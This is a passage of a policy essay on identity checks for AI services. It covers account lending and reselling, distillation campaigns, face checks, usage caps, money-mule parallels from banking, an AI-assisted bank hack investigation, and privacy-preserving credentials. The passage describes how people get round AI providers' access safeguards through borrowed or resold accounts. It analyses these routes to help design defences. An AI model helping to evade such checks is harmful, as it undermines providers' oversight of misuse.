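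This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on accounts from before Anthropic's document checks. A reseller who needs only another phone number and payment card can replace a banned account within hours. If the reseller also needs another person in front of a camera, it has to keep a supply of people or already verified accounts, and every ban uses some of it up. Having to wait for an open-weight model also hinders attackers. AISI regards that delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A check that delays attackers by only a few months can therefore be worth having if defenders use that time well.

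The better argument for the checks is that AI companies depend on them less than Chinese game companies do. A game company that gets a player's age wrong loses most of its control over that player. An AI company that is wrong about a user can still refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. Heavy users then need one new account after another, and the check makes each one harder to get. On this view, a borrowed AI account is useful only for a while, whereas a child may be able to play on a grandmother's game account throughout childhood.

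This approach is weak because the company has to recognise the wrong users before it can close their accounts. It has a reasonable chance of spotting distillation, which leaves patterns across many accounts, but a poor chance of spotting a programmer in an unsupported country who is fixing an ordinary bug. People like that seem to be most of the resellers' customers. Prices for resold access were low when Qian studied the trade in May, a month after Anthropic's document checks began, which suggests that bans had not yet made it unprofitable. The Information found resellers still in business in October.

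Much of this argument is also about safeguards that would work without any identity check. Anthropic could refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts even if every customer were anonymous. With an identity check, a banned person can't simply come back under another invented name and has to find somebody else who is willing to show their face. That takes much more effort for a student or a small reseller than for a large laboratory, and almost none for a child whose grandmother is willing to help.

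## Checks that continue after sign-up, and their costs

A grandmother who helps a child past a check at sign-up usually has to help only once. Providers can make lending harder by repeating the check later, limiting what one account can do, or making sure she has something to lose if she lends her account. These measures mostly hinder lenders who live far from the user or who value their accounts. Banks have used similar measures for years, so they have the longest record of what happens when verified people let others use their accounts.

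### Faces, devices and limits on use

A repeated face check shows the provider who is in front of the camera at that moment. It works best against sold accounts whose seller is no longer available, because the buyer can't produce the seller's face at the next check. If the holder is available for a share *a* of the checks, and the provider closes the account after one missed check, the chance that the account survives *n* checks is *a*<sup>*n*</sup>. With monthly checks, an account whose holder is available 90% of the time has about a 28% chance of lasting a year. A grandparent in the next room is available every time, so the account survives however often the company checks, as with Tencent's face checks.

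Tying an account to a device or hardware key shows the provider that a particular object is present. This stops a lender from sharing the account by sending a password to twenty people, since nobody can copy the key and only one person can hold it at a time. A lender who hands over the key also loses access, which matters to a security researcher who needs the account for work but not to someone who never wanted it. The measure does not detect a child using a grandmother's account on her own phone.

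A login code sent by text message is a weaker tie because it goes to the phone number, which a criminal can sometimes get moved to another SIM card. Cifas, a British non-profit that runs a database of fraud cases for its member companies, recorded 402% more unauthorised SIM swaps in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026).

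To enforce a usage limit per verified person, the provider counts the requests made under each identity without trying to find out who is sending them. In the earlier example, one API account served nearly 3,500 customers who each sent 50 requests a day. A cap of 500 requests a day would cut the reseller to ten customers, but it wouldn't affect a parent who lends an account to one child.

A cap also has to be high enough for honest people who use a model heavily. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day, and few companies would want to set a limit that low. Each AI company counts only the use of its own service, so a person who passes the check at four companies gets four allowances. Minors used several gaming platforms in the same way under the 2019 limits.

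### Watching for unusual use

A provider can also look for signs of lending in how an account is used, including when requests arrive, where they come from, how the customer pays and what the requests contain. Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns partly by comparing internet addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure. This approach works best against resellers, because hundreds of accounts under one operator tend to behave alike. It will often miss a single account lent to someone whose habits are similar to the holder's.

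Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers if lending is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a company's million accounts have been lent, and its detector catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 8,000 lent accounts and 9,900 ordinary ones, so more than half of the flagged customers will have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason to follow a flag with another check instead of closing the account at once, even though a willing lender may pass that check too.

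These checks reduce every customer's privacy, because the provider has to analyse what all of them write to find the few it is looking for. In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) reports a researcher's worry that companies can't catch the cleverer attempts at distillation without invading everybody's privacy. Anthropic is also working on safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. If those safeguards work, Anthropic will have less need to identify its users.

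### Money mules

A *money mule* is someone who moves criminals' money through their own bank account or lets somebody else use the account for this. The bank has usually checked the account holder's identity correctly. The Payments Association's *Money mules as a service* describes how criminals exploit genuine customers to get past fraud checks that focus on identity.

Cifas counts mule cases as misuse by the genuine account holder, separately from stolen identities and hijacked accounts. In the first half of 2026, its members recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud, nearly 40,000 account takeovers and more than 13,000 mule cases. The mule figure is probably the least complete of the three, because people who willingly lend their accounts, unlike victims of theft, have no reason to complain. AI companies have published no comparable breakdown.

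The regulator's count is much larger, even allowing for the longer period it covers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees British financial firms, found in a review that 25 firms had removed 194,084 customers as money mules between January 2022 and September 2023, according to Comsure, a consultancy. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so even if every removal involved a different person, the firms removed less than 0.4% of them. A far larger share of young Chinese gamers borrow accounts, though the firms have certainly not found every mule. But 194,084 is nearly eight times the number of accounts in the Alibaba campaign, so a reseller can find plenty of lenders even in a country where a very small share of people lend their accounts.

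It's harder to say whether the number of mules is growing. Cifas reported a 69% rise in mule cases between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. It also reported more than 22,000 cases in a new category for mules in all of 2025. If the two figures count the same thing, members recorded more than 14,000 cases in the second half of 2025, and the total had stopped rising by early 2026. The figure for the first half of 2025 was also unusually low. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that filings fell by 17% in that period, and that analysts attributed this to guidance to treat vulnerable customers more carefully rather than to less muling.

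Other countries have found many mule accounts too. ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) puts the number identified in India at about 2.7 million. Thailand closed more than 351,000 between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Both totals depend on how hard the authorities looked as well as on how many mule accounts there were.

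Crackdowns can also move the trade in accounts to another country. According to ANI's summary of a report by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, fraudsters targeting Indians switched from overseas accounts to Indian ones after the authorities acted against scam centres in Southeast Asia. If an AI company blocked accounts from one country where resellers recruit, the resellers would probably recruit in another.

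### Holding the lender responsible

Making the verified holder answer for what happens on an account gives the provider no new information about who is using it. The aim is to discourage lending in the first place. If a lender receives *m*, the chance of being caught is *d*, and the loss if caught is *L*, lending pays whenever:

*m* > *d* × *L*

In the UK, *L* can be very large, because money laundering carries a sentence of up to 14 years in prison. But the threat deters only people who know about it. FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30* cites a Cifas survey in which 22% of British adults thought muling was legal.

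Irish banks have also found many people who might lend their accounts. The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) reports that recruiters had approached almost half of young adults, and that a significant share of people aged 18 to 34 would consider letting others use their accounts. Some money mules are coerced or deceived, and heavier sentences do little to deter people who don't understand what they have agreed to.

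An AI company can usually threaten a lender with much less. It can close the account and perhaps demand payment for unpaid use. For a villager who never planned to use the account, *L* is close to zero, so almost any payment makes lending worthwhile.

The document check at sign-up is the easiest part of banks' know-your-customer (KYC) process for AI companies to copy, but it would do little to stop account lending. Banks find money mules mainly after the account opens. A victim often reports the missing money, and the bank can sometimes freeze it before it moves on. Reselling Claude to a programmer in Shanghai leaves no such victim, and Anthropic can't take back an answer. An AI company would therefore have to rely more on what it can read in the requests.

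### Warnings between companies and duties on resellers

Someone whom one company removes for lending an account can try again at another, unless the first company warns the second. British firms share such warnings through Cifas's National Fraud Database. Sharing warnings works best against people who lend repeatedly, and it misses anyone who hasn't been caught before.

According to Comsure, the 25 firms in the FCA's review reported only 37% of the mules they had removed to the database, and one firm reported just 6%. Professional Security, a trade magazine, explains that some firms' policies left out attempted fraud, small losses or customers of certain ages. The database's standard of proof also requires evidence that the mule knew what they were doing.

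That standard makes the database less complete, but it protects innocent customers, who could lose accounts at many companies instead of one because of a wrong entry. Payments Industry Intelligence reports that RUSI, a British security think tank, wants firms to share more data in real time, before money disappears through several accounts. Faster sharing would leave less time to find out whether the account holder was a criminal or a frightened teenager.

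Anthropic shares what it calls technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. A mistaken warning about a group of internet addresses does less harm than a mistaken database entry about a named person. Warnings about addresses also go out of date sooner, because a reseller can change addresses more easily than a person can change identity.

Resellers may know things about their customers that the AI company doesn't, and placing duties on resellers makes use of that knowledge. OpenAI's approval scheme and the proposed US rule for cloud companies both do this. Such duties can stop a registered business from carelessly passing on access. They have much less effect on resellers who never apply for approval, who seem to be the usual kind in the Chinese market for Claude.

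### Tracing a suspect without an identity record

Identity records can help investigators even when they don't prevent misuse, but they are least reliable for the people investigators most want to find. Suppose a company has a million accounts and 10,000 of them are borrowed, so its records correctly identify the user of 99% of accounts. If 100 attackers use the service and 80 of them have borrowed accounts, the records correctly identify only 20 of the attackers.

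CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an October 2026 investigation into a hacking campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing network security, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Shinhan Bank said the attacks had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 of its customers, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

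The attacker had left folders open on the internet that contained records of Claude Code sessions, settings for ARTEX and files that Claude Code had saved between sessions. In one session, somebody had asked for help writing a security researcher's résumé, which included a Telegram account, age, education history and location in the Chinese city of Maoming. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker, who might be a 26-year-old living in Guangdong province.

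The evidence ties the files more firmly to the attacks than to this person. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the targets in the files overlapped with the banks known to have been hacked, so investigators could link the files to the attacks with high confidence. But a résumé can contain false details, or somebody else's. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike can't confirm the link to the 26-year-old. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter.

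Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, since the suspect wasn't hiding behind an anonymous account. This is a persuasive point about how CrowdStrike found its lead, but a register might have helped investigators test that lead. If an AI company had checked the identity of the holder of an account used in the attacks, investigators could have compared that person's details with the résumé. A match would have made the case against the suspect much stronger, and a mismatch might have cleared him or led to someone who had lent out the account.

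The attacker used DeepSeek as the main model behind ARTEX, probably through a reseller, and used models from Zhipu and xAI in some of the Claude Code sessions. A complete account history would have required records from several companies in two countries, and one of those companies may have been a reseller with no reason to keep them. The open folders held these sessions in one place.

Investigators can't count on a suspect being so careless. Still, this case and Anthropic's distillation investigations suggest that ordinary traces of use can reveal a user's name without an identity document. These traces come from the person using the account, who may not be the person who passed the identity check.

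### Stored documents and faces

Any company that stores identity documents risks having them stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who had compromised one of its customer-service contractors might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Three months earlier, attackers had taken about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents submitted for verification, although Tea had told users it would delete the selfies after checking them.

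Anthropic leaves its users' documents and selfies with Persona. Anthropic says its partners encrypt the data in storage and in transit, that contracts limit how they may use it, and that nobody uses it to train Anthropic's models. It allows disclosure to anyone else only when the law requires it. These protections are sensible, but Discord's case shows that thieves can also attack a contractor. Encryption doesn't help much if the thieves get into the account of an employee who can open the files.

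Repeated face checks make this problem worse. A company that checks somebody once can delete the images soon afterwards and keep only the result. To confirm later that the same person is still there, it has to keep an image of their face, or a mathematical description of it, for as long as the account stays open. If that data is stolen, the person can't replace their face as they could a passport. Repeated checks do the most to make lending an account inconvenient, but they also require the company to hold sensitive data for the longest time.

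### People the checks shut out

Anthropic refuses identity documents that are expired or damaged, and temporary paper ones. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Most of them probably aren't seeking access to a frontier model, but somebody with an expired passport or a refugee's papers might be. If such people can't verify their own identity, they have the same reason to borrow an account as somebody the company meant to exclude.

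Companies can also shut out people who passed the check at sign-up. British financial firms ended 45,091 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). Some of this tenfold rise may come from changes in which firms report. The figures don't show how many of the customers were innocent. Anthropic lets people appeal bans, which should correct some mistakes, but people who don't appeal stay shut out.

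People who lend their accounts for money may lose more than they realise. In the first half of 2026, 57% of the mules in Cifas's records were under 30 and 17% were under 21. The buyers and recruiters behind them are harder to identify and often keep their money when an account closes. Someone who sells an AI account may also lose their own chance to use the service. OpenAI accepts each person's identity only once, so a villager who takes a few dollars today could find in five years that their identity is already in use. If companies share warnings, that person could also lose access to other companies' services.

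AI companies could reduce this harm by letting people reclaim their identities. A holder who regretted the sale could prove who they were, cancel the old account and start again, without a permanent mark against them. This might also damage the resale trade, because no buyer could be sure of keeping an account. Young Chinese gamers already faced that risk when sellers reclaimed accounts they had rented out. But a dishonest seller could repeatedly sell and reclaim the same identity, so the company would need to limit how often anyone could reclaim one.

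### Proving one fact without a name

Some of the privacy loss comes from asking for far more than the provider needs. A service for adults needs to know that a customer is over 18, but a passport also shows the customer's name, nationality and exact date of birth. With a *privacy-preserving credential*, an issuer such as a government checks the person once and puts a signed record on their phone. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone uses one to show the service that a trusted issuer has signed a record with a date of birth more than 18 years ago.

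The same method can limit each person to one account. The issuer gives each person one secret number, *s*, which stays on the phone. When the person joins a service, the phone calculates a tag:

*t* = *F*(*s*, service)

*F* is practically impossible to reverse, so the service can't work out *s* from *t*. The phone also proves that it calculated the tag from a secret the issuer had signed. If the same person tries to open a second account, the service receives the same tag and refuses. Another service receives an unrelated tag, so the two companies can't combine their records.

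A company could also limit use without learning users' names. To allow *q* requests a month, it would accept tags of the form *F*(*s*, service, month, *i*), where *i* runs from 1 to *q*, and refuse any tag it had already seen. Even the company could not tell which requests in a month came from the same person.

None of this proves who is holding the phone. A grandmother can unlock hers, confirm that she is over 18 and hand it to her grandchild, and the service will receive a valid proof. Manufacturers can make the secret very hard to copy from the phone. This stops a lender from sending it to a hundred strangers, but the lender can still approve requests for one of them.

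Credentials of this kind may make lending safer for the lender, because the service has no name to pass to investigators and companies can't use unrelated tags to warn each other about the same person. Hiding which requests belong together would also remove some of the patterns that Anthropic uses to find distillation.

The cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed two partial remedies in 2001. One is to base all of a person's credentials on the same secret, so that lending one means lending all of them. Someone who would rent out an AI account for $30 might hesitate if the renter could also use their bank account. But a parent may trust a child that far, and a person with no other credentials risks nothing more by lending. The other remedy is to let a trusted authority uncover the holder's name under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This restores tracing for serious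 cases while keeping names from the AI company, but it identifies the person who passed the check, not the person who borrowed the account.
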